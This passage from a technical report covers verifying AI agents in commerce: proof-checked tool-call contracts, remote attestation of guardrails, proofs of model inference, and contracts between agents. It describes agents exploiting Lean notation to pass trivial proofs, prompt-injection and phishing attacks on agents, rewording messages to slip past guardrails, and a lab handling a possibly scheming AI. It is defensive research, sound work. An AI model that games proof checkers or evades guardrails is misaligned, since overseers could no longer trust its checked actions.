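Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent to attach a proof to each tool call. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides sign a contract written in a formal language, and a program called the Airlock enforces it. The main parts of the contract are:

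- **The state.** This is a record of everything relevant to the contract, including the money committed so far, the bookings, the hotel ratings, the visa's status and everyone who has received the passport.
- **The constraint.** This is a condition that the state must satisfy at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and every hotel it books must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10.
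- **The view.** This is the part of the state that the agent can see. Here the agent sees all of the records, but not the contents of the passport.
- **The tool models.** Each tool's model defines which states can arise during a call. It has to include failures, half-finished operations and changes that other people cause in the meantime.

Write *C*(*s*) if state *s* satisfies the constraint, and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) if the tool's model allows state *s*′ during a call with input *i* that starts in state *s*. The statement that the agent must prove is called the obligation. It requires two things for every state *s* that satisfies *C* and matches the agent's view while the contract is running:

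1. At least one state *s*′ satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′).
2. Every such *s*′ satisfies *C*(*s*′).

Therefore, every outcome the model allows must satisfy the constraint in every state that the agent can't rule out. The model must also allow at least one outcome. Otherwise, "every outcome satisfies the constraint" would be true automatically, and the agent could get approval for a call that the model doesn't cover.

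Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a suitably rated hotel for 1,100, including fees. During the call, the committed total is 900 until the Airlock records the booking, and 2,000 after that. Both totals are within the limit, so the agent can prove the obligation. A booking for 1,200 euros could raise the total to 2,100, which is over the limit, so the obligation is false and a sound checker won't accept any proof of it.

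The agent can prove this only because it can see the total. If the view hid the total, the agent could not rule out that the full 2,000 euros were already committed, so it could not prove that even a 1-euro booking was safe. If a fee is unknown, the proof must likewise hold for every fee the model allows, whereas the solver-based monitor described earlier could approve a payment if some possible fee kept it within the limit.

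A fixed rule can be stricter than the constraint requires. Limiting each of the three nights to 600 euros would keep the total below 2,000, but it would also forbid paying 900 for the first night and 500 for each of the others, a total of 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that any safe rule based on the same view and tool models permits only calls whose obligation is true. Requiring a proof of the obligation therefore never forces the parties to add restrictions the contract doesn't need.

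For a simple budget, though, a monitor that keeps a running total could make the same decisions without proofs. Proofs become useful when the constraint is too complicated for the monitor to decide by itself. The Airlock can enforce a constraint even if no algorithm could decide every case, because it only checks the proof the agent supplies.

### The checking loop

The agent works through the task one call at a time:

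1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and supplies a proof. It can write the proof itself or get it from a separate program.
3. The Airlock forms the obligation from the contract, the tool's model and the view.
4. The checker tests the proof against that obligation.
5. If the proof is correct and still current, the Airlock runs the call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

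The Airlock must form the obligation itself, because an agent that supplied its own statement could prove something trivial instead. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited a weakness of this kind in a system that accepted Lean proofs, by changing the notation in which the statement was written.

The world can change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request therefore limits how many control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must show that the call would be safe after any number of steps up to that limit. If too many steps pass, or another call runs first, the agent needs a new proof.

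The control step can also prevent breaches that happen when the agent does nothing. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 1,000 euros. The jobs cost up to 60 euros an hour, and stopping them takes up to half an hour, so the Airlock must keep 30 euros in reserve. If the bill is 860 euros, the Airlock can wait another hour, because the bill will then be at most 920 and stopping the jobs will add at most 30. At 920 it must stop them at once, because waiting another hour could bring the final bill to 1,010.

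### The travel agency's agent at work

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the method with a session in which the agency's agent tries to serve its own employer. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. Nobody has rated the hotel, so the agent can't prove that the booking satisfies the constraint.

The contract leaves ratings to an "expert", a language model with a fixed prompt that both sides chose when they signed. The expert gives the Belvedere a 5. The agent asks again, hoping for a better score, but the Airlock returns the recorded rating. The agent then finds the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for 900 euros.

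Later, an email that claims to come from the visa office asks the agent to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent believes it and tries to send the passport. The Airlock rejects the call because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock cannot detect the trick, or the agent's earlier bias towards the Belvedere, and doesn't need to. The agent also cannot copy the passport into an ordinary message, because it never receives the passport's contents.

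### Releasing the payment

Before work begins, the family places 300 euros in escrow with the Airlock, which holds the money until the job is done. The agency can claim it only by proving the contract's goal, which is that each of the three nights has a confirmed booking and the visa has been granted.

The payment tool enforces this through its model, which allows an outcome only if the goal holds. Since every obligation requires at least one possible outcome, the agent can't prove the payment obligation without proving the goal. In the example, the agent tries to claim the money while the visa is pending, and the Airlock rejects the call. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock pays the agency. The family doesn't have to approve the payment and can't block it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control step returns the money to the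 family.

Both sides are therefore bound, since the agency can't collect early and the family can't refuse to pay for finished work. But nothing guarantees that the agent will finish. If it spends 900 euros on the first night and 1,100 on the second, both bookings satisfy the constraint, but no money is left for the third. The family would get its 300 euros back but could still have to pay for two nights of a trip it can't complete. A clause reserving 300 euros for each night not yet booked would prevent this by limiting the second booking to 800 euros, but somebody has to think of it before signing.

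### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that, once the contract has started, the constraint holds at every moment until the contract closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What must be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements. | A bug lets a false proof through. |
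| Complete tool models | Each model includes every effect that a permitted call can have on the state. | A retry books a room twice, but the model allows for only one booking. |
| Correct start and control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint, and the control step never breaks it. | The control step waits too long and misses the deadline. |
| Faithful execution | The Airlock follows its own procedure and runs exactly the call it checked. | Somebody changes the amount after the check. |

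The proof is by induction, much like a proof about a loop. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraint. Control steps preserve it by assumption. For a tool call, the accepted proof covers every outcome in the model, and the model covers everything that can happen. The constraint therefore holds throughout each operation and at the start of the next one.

None of the four assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. Ciliberto and colleagues formalised their definitions and proofs in Lean, which verifies the mathematics, but a hotel's booking system could still behave differently from its model. To rely less on any single checker, the parties can run several and require all of them to accept, so that only one needs to be sound.

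Anyone, including the travel agency, may host the Airlock, provided that both parties can use remote attestation to confirm which software is running. Both parties can also read its log of accepted calls and proofs.

### From the records to the world

The theorem is about the Airlock's records. To protect the family's actual money and passport, the system must meet three further conditions.

**The records must match reality.** Suppose the Airlock counted a payment only when the receipt arrived. After the agent sent a payment of 1,100 euros, the recorded total would still be 900, so the agent could prove that another payment of 1,100 was safe. The family could end up spending 3,100 euros. The Airlock must therefore record the full amount before it sends the instruction. For every payment, this gives

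amount charged ≤ limit set with the payment provider ≤ amount recorded.

The charges cannot exceed 2,000 euros if they stay within the recorded amounts and those amounts total no more than 2,000 euros. The Airlock's own procedure enforces the limit on the recorded total, and engineers can verify this. Keeping the charges within the recorded amounts depends on the payment provider enforcing its limit, which the family has to take on trust or support with other evidence. Bookings have a similar weakness. A digital signature can show that a confirmation came from the hotel's booking service, but the hotel may still give the room to somebody else.

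**The constraint must be adequate.** Whenever the records satisfy the constraint, the actual outcome must be one the parties consider safe. For the budget, this follows from the inequalities above. The constraint would be inadequate if the family meant the 2,000 euros to cover the visa fee too but the contract counted only hotels.

**The agent must be isolated**, with no way to act except through the Airlock. Tool-call monitors need the same complete mediation. If the agent had the family's card number, it could pay a hotel directly and the charge would not appear in the records. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a sandbox whose only network connection, if any, is to the company that runs the agent's model. Anything the agent sends to that company leaves the sandbox, so the parties must decide whether the company may see it. Once the agent is isolated, engineers can assess the tools once and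 reuse the result for every agent.

Isolation restricts the agent but not its principal. The Airlock can protect the passport and the escrow because it holds them, but it can't hold the supplier's truck. Payment on delivery would give the supplier a reason to send the truck, provided the gate scan came from a source the buyer trusted. The method is therefore strongest for things software can control completely, such as payments, documents and access to accounts.

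### When the contract is wrong

A proof shows that an action satisfies the contract, but satisfying the contract may not give the parties what they wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. One side may also propose clauses that each look reasonable but together favour that side.

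They suggest using other AI agents to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but would surprise the parties. Judgements left to an expert model need a separate check, because a hotel could write its description to win a good rating from the model. The proof would correctly show that the hotel was rated 8, even if the family would hate it.

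An experiment by Koomullil gives some idea of how far a specification can differ from what its author intended. An agent running on GPT-5 worked with files in a sandbox. Before each action, a gate checked formal conditions in Lean, such as whether the file belonged to the user or was old enough to delete. Koomullil had planned to trick the agent into dangerous actions with planted instructions, but the agent refused more than 95 per cent of the time, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly.

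The gate blocked 12 of the 18 unsafe actions, or 67 per cent, short of the 95 per cent target Koomullil had set in advance. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The gate also let through all six harmless actions that deleted or changed files. With so few cases, these percentages are rough. The six unsafe actions that got through all satisfied the written conditions. One moved a recently changed file, which was allowed because the rule for moving files had no condition on age. The other five were deletions within the limit of five that Koomullil had set, and only the sixth deletion broke the rule. He argues that these five should not have counted as unsafe, which would make the result 12 out of 13. In either case, his list of unsafe actions did not match his formal rules, and no proof could have settled which one he meant.

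His method also gives weaker protection against unexpected outcomes. It checks one condition before an action and another after it, whereas the Airlock requires a proof about every possible outcome before the action starts. If a check after a payment finds that the total is too high, the money is already gone.

### Finding proofs in time

The Airlock blocks any call without an accepted proof, so a safe call may never run. No general procedure can find a proof for every true obligation, and even when a proof exists, the agent may find it only after its request has expired. For example, a hotel offer might disappear while the agent is still trying to prove that it can afford the room.

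Many obligations should be easy to prove, because they involve only simple arithmetic or a short list of cases. Lean can often prove these automatically, and language models have become much better at finding harder proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues also propose reusable modules that combine a tool with its model and a set of proved facts. A payment module could include a proof of the maximum cost of a payment, and agents could use the module under many contracts. The parties would still have to check that two modules don't interfere with each other.

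It is unknown whether all this works well enough in practice. The travel session only illustrates the system, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave evaluation to later work. They want future tests to measure how long proofs take, how many requests expire, the overhead of the whole system and how often the agent completes useful work. They would also count rejected calls, because an Airlock could prevent every unsafe call by rejecting all calls. FORGE's strictest rules, for example, stopped nearly all attacks but left most tasks unfinished.

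Their theory also covers only one agent under one contract. It doesn't yet deal with several agents sharing a budget, or with a travel agency that subcontracts part of the work. An enforceable contract can also harm people who never signed it, for example by making a threat or a price-fixing agreement more credible.

### Evidence that is not a proof

In some systems, "proof" means something weaker. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) attaches a bundle of evidence to each action, including approval receipts, recorded assumptions and material for replaying what happened. This can help an investigator find out who authorised an action and why, but it does not establish that every possible outcome of the action complies with the agreement. If the travel agency's agent had already committed 900 euros and then made a booking for 1,200, a complete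 and authentic set of receipts could show who approved the booking, but the family would still be 100 euros over budget.

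## Proving which model and software is running

The buyer can read the program that controls the truck, but the supplier can still start a different one on Wednesday night. A tool-call monitor, an Airlock and a clean test record don't solve this, because each restricts or describes one particular agent and the supplier may be running another. The buyer needs evidence of what is running on a machine it can't visit.

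### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Phones use one to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent them to customers with sensitive data. Remote attestation also needs hashes, which are short strings that software computes from files. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same hash.

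Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how a distant user can check which program produced an answer. For the delivery agent, it would work like this:

1. The supplier publishes the program's source code. The buyer compiles it and computes the hash that the finished program should have.
2. The environment computes the hash of the program it actually loads. Engineers call this the measurement.
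3. The program receives the buyer's request, and perhaps some secret data from the supplier, and produces an answer. It then hashes the request and the answer together.
4. The environment puts both hashes into a report and signs it with a key that the supplier can't read.
5. The buyer checks that the signature leads back to a key published by the company behind the hardware, that the measurement equals its own hash, and that the second hash fits the request it sent and the answer it received.

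Each comparison in the last step blocks a different fraud. If the buyer didn't check the measurement, the supplier could run another program in a genuine environment. If the buyer didn't check the second hash, the supplier could attach a genuine report to a false answer. A new random number in each request also stops the supplier from reusing an old report. The first step takes some care, because compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, and the buyer's hash is useful only if everyone gets the same one.

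A report describes the program only at the moment of the check, so the supplier could pass on Monday, shut the program down and start another on Wednesday. To make the restriction last, the parties must give the measured program something that no other program has. For example, the program could create a signing key inside the environment on Monday, and the depot could agree to release the truck only on orders signed with that key. This works only if the depot keeps to the agreement, which is hard to guarantee when the supplier owns the depot.

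### Whom the buyer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the supplier with trust in whoever makes or runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's cloud, so their users must trust Amazon to measure programs correctly and to protect the signing keys. If the hardware is an Intel chip, users must trust Intel. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that the user depends on the vendor's firmware and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, power use or similar signals.

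Physical security matters too. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of such hardware, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine, and an attacker who extracts a signing key can forge reports. A supplier that keeps the server on its own premises has plenty of time to try this, so the buyer should prefer a machine in the data centre of a company that gains nothing from the deal.

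The attestation signatures could also fail. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a US government statement of 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The statement does not name the systems, so it gives no specific reason to distrust attestation signatures. But a buyer that relies on them for a long contract should be able to replace the signature scheme before the contract ends.

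### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues apply attestation to guardrails, programs that check an agent's messages or tool calls and block the unacceptable ones. A developer could advertise a guardrail but never switch it on. Users can't check by inspecting the agent, because the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret.

The proposed solution splits the agent in two. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The environment measures this wrapper before the developer loads the private part of the agent into it. The report therefore identifies the guardrail exactly and reveals nothing about the private part.

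The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model. They tried changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report and the text of the answer, and the user's check detected every change. The isolated environment slowed the agent's responses and the guardrails by 25 to 38 per cent. In one test the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing a report took another tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Because the whole guardrail system has to fit in memory, the server cost 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, but still only 19 cents an hour.

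This overhead is low enough for many commercial agents. The greater problem is that a valid report shows that a guardrail ran, but not how well it works. One of the two guardrails used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On the test data, it caught 54 per cent of the unsafe text, and 41 per cent of the text it flagged was harmless.

Users can check the guardrail only if its code is public, so a dishonest developer can run it privately and reword an unsafe message until it passes. If each wording had an independent 46 per cent chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 95 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while its developer uses it to spread false advice. They warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

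If the private part of the agent can run commands inside the environment, it may also be able to bypass the guardrail, even though the measurement is still correct. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to text, such as instructions, that can't run as code. In these tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers. The report shows that the wrapper sent the text there for classification, but users have to trust that the company ran the right model.

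These limits come from the measured program rather than from attestation itself, because a report is only as useful as the program it identifies. If that program were an Airlock instead of a content filter, the same kind of report would show that the agent could act only with an accepted proof.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Attestation can cover a model's weights if the measured program loads them and includes their hash in its report. Cryptography offers an alternative that doesn't require trusted hardware. It starts with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a piece of data but, unlike the commitments discussed in the rest of this report, doesn't limit anyone's conduct.

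The simplest way to commit to a model is to publish a hash of its weights. If the supplier later shows somebody a set of weights, that person can check whether they are the same ones. For large files, the hash is usually built as a Merkle tree. Software cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a single block belongs to the file, the supplier provides the block and the neighbouring hash at each level, which is only 20 hashes for a million blocks.

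If the supplier secretly uses a public model, a plain hash can reveal this, because anyone can hash that model and compare. Song's system prevents this by adding a secret random number before hashing.

The supplier must publish the root before the request arrives. Almost any answer is the output of some weights, so proving only that some network produced it means very little. Otherwise, the supplier could build a tiny network that always writes "send Thursday" and correctly prove that this network wrote the answer. If the supplier publishes the root on Monday, it has to prove that the weights matching that root produced Wednesday's answer.

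### Proofs that the model produced the answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The supplier proves that it knows weights that match the published root and produce the answer from the buyer's request. The buyer only has to check the proof, and doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. The supplier must express the model's whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. Multiplication and addition translate directly, but a language model also uses exponentials, square roots and other functions that don't. Most systems replace these with tables of precomputed values and prove that each value used came from a table.

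In 2024, zkLLM could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately. Each proof shows that the committed weights turn the numbers entering the layer into the numbers leaving it. Hashes connect the proofs, so the supplier can't feed a layer anything but the previous layer's output. Different machines can prove different layers at the same time.

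On an ordinary processor, Wang's system took 94 seconds to prove one layer of a very small model. For GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, Wang projects about 68 seconds a layer on a graphics processor, or 14 minutes for the whole model. Twelve processors in parallel would need about two minutes. This is no gain in speed over zkLLM, which handled roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Wang's system does improve accuracy and proof size. Its tables have 65,536 entries and barely change the model's predictions, and all the proofs together take up about 83 kilobytes. Wang recommends the method for audits and for decisions important enough to wait for, but not for live conversation.

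Proofs of this kind cover a whole-number copy of the model, while a commercial service runs the model in fast, rounded arithmetic. Song points out that their outputs can diverge over a long text or when two next words are almost equally likely. An honest provider then can't prove the answer it gave. The proofs are also still slow. By Song's account, the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a run as a fast commercial server takes to read the prompt.

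### Checking a sample of the computation

Song's own system proves facts about the calculation the service actually performed. The provider first publishes a root that covers the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for drawing words. The model then answers at normal speed while software records its intermediate results. Afterwards, the provider commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within normal rounding error.

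The sample size follows from a short calculation. If a fraction *σ* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is

(1 − *σ*)ᵏ.

If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a cheat might retry up to 2⁶⁴ times until a sample misses the wrong work, which raises the total chance to about 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws 105 checks for each of three groups (the work on the prompt, the work on the answer and the choice of words), or 315 in all.

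This catches the common ways a provider might cheat to save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the work wrong, and cutting the precision of the weights affects most of it. But a provider that cheats on just under half of the work may go undetected every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving.

This tolerance is a serious weakness for the purchasing agent. The supplier wants to change the answer, not save computing time, and it may need to alter only one word. Replacing "Thursday" with "Friday" in "We will send the truck on Thursday" changes only one word in seven. Song acknowledges that the system does not promise to catch such small changes. The method is better suited to a customer who suspects the provider of selling a cheap model under an expensive name than to one who suspects it of tampering with a particular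 decision.

Proving is also still slow for all but small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, took 450 seconds on one graphics processor. That run used about half as many checks and offered a weaker guarantee, and Song has yet to prove that this faster version keeps secret everything it should. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Song has run the system with only a handful of checks. The agent can, however, answer first and supply the proof later. A buyer could act on a small order at once and use the proof later in a dispute, but would want to see the proof before cancelling a backup order.

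### Cheaper checks

A buyer who has a copy of the weights can check which model the provider ran without needing a cryptographic proof. In TOPLOC, the provider records a compact fingerprint of some of the largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer as the model generates text. The buyer then runs the finished text through its own copy and compares the numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and a model can also process a finished text faster than it can generate it.

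Fingerprints work well for open models. Song notes that the checker needs the weights and the full text that the model read, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have. Even a supplier with an open model may refuse to share this text, because it includes private instructions that might reveal the lowest price the supplier would accept.

Customers can run a model equality test without the provider's help. They send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Suppose the real model answers a certain question with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 40 per cent of the time. If the provider has replaced the model completely, about 65 answers are enough to detect the switch, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of missing it.

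A partial switch is much harder to detect. If the provider sends only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the rate of "yes" falls from 60 to 58 per cent, and the customer needs about 6,500 answers. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a tenth of the difference takes a hundred times as many answers. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also answer those with the real model and use the substitute for everything else. If the weights are closed, the customer has no trusted copy and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. That comparison may reveal a change, but it can't show which model the provider was running originally.

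Equality tests are still useful because customers can run them on their own. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for language models sold as a service. It found no cryptographic or hardware defence against a dishonest provider that customers could adopt on their own. A large buyer can demand attestation as a condition of the contract, but a small one may have to rely on equality tests instead.

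### Agents that call someone else's model

Many suppliers' agents are small programs that send prompts to a closed model run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and act on the replies. The supplier could edit a reply before acting on it, or invent one. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

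Their framework starts with an identity document that lists the agent's parts and the kind of proof required for each. For calls to a closed model, they recommend Web Proofs. Both ends of an encrypted web connection normally hold the same keys, so the supplier could write a false reply and encrypt it to look genuine. In a Web Proof, a notary takes part in the connection, typically by holding a share of the keys, so the supplier can't forge a reply alone. The notary signs the record, and the supplier then shows the relevant parts without revealing its password for the service.

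Grigor and colleagues found that calls with Web Proofs usually took less than three times as long as direct calls. For public information such as market prices, they suggest a method with less overhead, in which a small attested program fetches the data. They combined both methods in a trading agent that produced proofs for each of its decisions. Unlike with a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the overhead of a Web Proof doesn't grow with the size of the model, because the proof covers only the messages.

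A Web Proof also leaves the model company unchecked. It shows that the company's server sent a certain reply to a certain prompt, but it would still be valid if the company had quietly switched to a cheaper model. Grigor and colleagues treat the company as trusted, which is often reasonable for a delivery contract because the supplier has a stake in whether one truck leaves on Thursday and OpenAI does not.

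Suppliers can also cheat by choosing among genuine answers. In the earlier example of the two-word reply, the delivery agent had at least a 16 per cent chance of breaking its promise. If the supplier asks 14 times, it has over a 91 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that breaks the promise. It can then present that answer with a valid proof and say nothing about the others. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can suppress answers this way. Song's system has a related weakness, since the provider can redraw one of the random numbers that determine the wording until it likes the result.

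The parties can partly close this gap by deriving the randomness from two numbers, one from each side, and having the supplier commit to its number before it sees the buyer's. The supplier then has only one valid answer to each request. It can still withhold that answer and claim that the server failed, so the contract should treat a missing answer as a breach.

The methods differ in what they tell the buyer about each part of the agent:

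| Method | Weights | Instructions | Tools | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the whole agent | Exact, if the measured program loads them | Exact, if the report includes them | The code that calls them | Only the limits that the measured code enforces |
| Attestation of a guardrail | Nothing | Nothing | That calls passed through the guardrail | Nothing without a new report |
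| Proof covering every layer | Match the published root | Only what the proven input contains | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proof covering a sample | Match the root for more than half of the work | Match the published root, but stay hidden | Not whether their results are true | Nothing |
| Activation fingerprint | Match the checker's copy | Match the text the checker holds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equality test | Probably the same, on the tested prompts | Only changes that affect the answers | Nothing | A forecast, if nothing changes |
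| Web Proof | Only the model company's word | The messages sent to the model | The recorded calls | Nothing |

### The right model can still break its promise

The last column is nearly empty because a buyer can know which model is running without knowing what it will do next. GPT-5.2 broke 15 per cent of its announcements in one game and 97 per cent in another, though a perfect proof of its weights would have been equally valid in both.

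In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested identity checks in a simulation of eight organisations whose agents send one another requests. Before an agent handles a request, their system compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with an approved list. Without any defences, attackers who swapped the model always succeeded, and those who rewrote the instructions succeeded 73 per cent of the time. With the comparison in place, both attacks failed every time.

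Across all 14 kinds of attack, including some unrelated to an agent's identity, the full system raised the share of attacks contained from 43 to 84 per cent. It does not defend against prompt injection, because that leaves the model, the tools and the approved instructions unchanged. The simulation was also easier than real life. All the software ran in one process without signed hardware reports, and the system checked only the first agent to receive a request, not the agents that the first one passed it to.

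*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. In Xie's model, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent have different information about what a product is worth to the buyer. Both may follow the same rule for a fair price and still fail to agree, because each applies the rule to its own estimate. Verification can make the trade possible only if it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule helps when the buyer fears that the agent will ignore the rule and charge as much as it can, but not when the buyer doubts the seller's estimate.

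The purchasing agent usually doubts whether the truck will come. Proof of the weights addresses this doubt only indirectly, by linking the model to other evidence about it. A test record of 3,000 deliveries without a failure is evidence about future orders only while the weights and instructions stay the same, and attestation or a published root can show that they have. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a way to build this proof into the test itself. An auditor loads test code and questions into a trusted execution environment, and the provider loads its encrypted model, without either showing its material to the other. The environment runs the test, and the auditor and provider publish the result with a signed report that identifies the model and the test. A buyer can then check that the model answering it today is the one that passed.

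Some disputes are about the data an agent relies on. A supplier's agent might run exactly the promised software and accurately repeat a stock record that wrongly lists parts as being in the warehouse. CCTI, a research centre announced in November 2026 with a grant of £2.4 million, wants to extend cryptographic proofs to claims about production, emissions and finances. Sources such as instruments and record systems would sign their data, so that an agent could prove a claim from the data without revealing it. A signed sensor reading can still be wrong, for example if somebody has moved the sensor. The centre hypothesises that such proofs will help agents reach agreements, but it has not yet published results.

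### When the verifier is a model

All of these checks work only if the verifier can trust its own computer. A language model often can't, because whoever hosts it controls everything it reads.

*Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) considers the extreme case of a laboratory that suspects its AI of scheming, meaning that the AI pretends to share the laboratory's goals while pursuing others. The laboratory wants to offer the AI a deal, such as a donation to a cause the AI values if it reveals that it is misaligned. Even if the offer is sincere, the AI has little reason to believe it, because the laboratory controls its training data, the results of its tools and the text in front of it. The laboratory could fake the website of a foundation that promises to honour such deals, or forge a signed contract. Even a phrase that the laboratory promises to use only when telling the truth could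 be part of a test to see whether the AI will confess.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* also describes AI systems as badly placed to verify promises, because humans control so much of what they see and remember. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) says that credible communication is likely to be difficult by default, and proposes rules about when companies may deceive their models. Such rules help only if the model has reason to believe that the company follows them.

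Remote attestation doesn't solve the problem. To check a report, the model needs the hardware maker's public key, a way to do the arithmetic and a random number that the other side couldn't predict. If it looks up the key, the host can supply a false one. If it uses a tool for the arithmetic, the host can make the tool return "valid". The model could instead work through the calculation in its own text, using a key memorized in training, but the host can edit that text as the model writes it. The laboratory that trained the model could also have trained it on the wrong key. The host can also run a thousand copies of the model, give each a different story and keep the one that accepts the deal.

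Potham proposes several mechanisms, including escrow and blockchain contracts, that together would form a chain of trust. He has medium confidence in the framework and says it is unclear how well the mechanisms resist tampering. Some of them would also work for an AI running outside the laboratory's control, which is in a much better position because it can receive information through channels the laboratory doesn't own.

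The same question arises in ordinary trade whenever one side hosts the other side's agent. A buyer that runs its purchasing agent on its own server has no reason to fake the supplier's report. But if the agent runs on a marketplace that the supplier owns, "attestation valid" may be just text that the supplier showed it. In that case, the buyer should check the report on its own computer and keep the power to cancel the backup order there too. The check took 5 milliseconds in tests by Jin and colleagues.

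## Contracts and mediators between agents

Even if a buyer knows which agent it is dealing with, that agent may still gain by breaking its promise. The two sides can change that incentive with a contract or a mediator. A contract leaves the agent free to break its promise but makes it pay the other side if it does. A mediator is a third party that follows a published plan when acting for players who choose to delegate to it. A navigation app that routes the drivers who follow it is a rough example.

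### Paying for a breach

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other an amount *t*. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
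| Defect | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3 − *t*. If the other defects, cooperating yields *t* and defecting yields 1. Cooperation is better in both cases when *t* is more than 1. Both players would sign, because they get 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

In the trust game, the payment, like any other penalty, must exceed 10 to deter the supplier. A smaller payment still helps because the money goes to the buyer. With a payment of 4, a buyer who relies on a broken promise ends up with 4, the same as if it had not relied. The buyer then no longer needs to estimate how likely the supplier is to deliver, as long as it knows it will get the money.

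### Letting a third party choose

Now suppose the players have no contract but can each delegate their move to a mediator. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows a player's payoff for each choice.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
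| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the other player delegates, delegating is the best reply, so it is an equilibrium for both players to delegate. Delegating also never gives a lower payoff than defecting. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does with programs that read each other's code.

The mediator must cooperate only when both players delegate. If it also cooperated for a player who delegated alone, the other player could stay out, defect and earn 3.

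A mediator makes no payments and does not need to observe what the agents did, because its response depends only on which agents have delegated to it. But like a tool-call monitor, it needs complete control of the action.

### From trained agents to language models

Researchers first tried such contracts on agents that learn by trial and error. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes payments that depend on what happens in a game, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts. In one game, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents never do it, and no agent would sign a contract that only required it to clean. A contract with payments lets the agents who eat apples pay another agent to clean.

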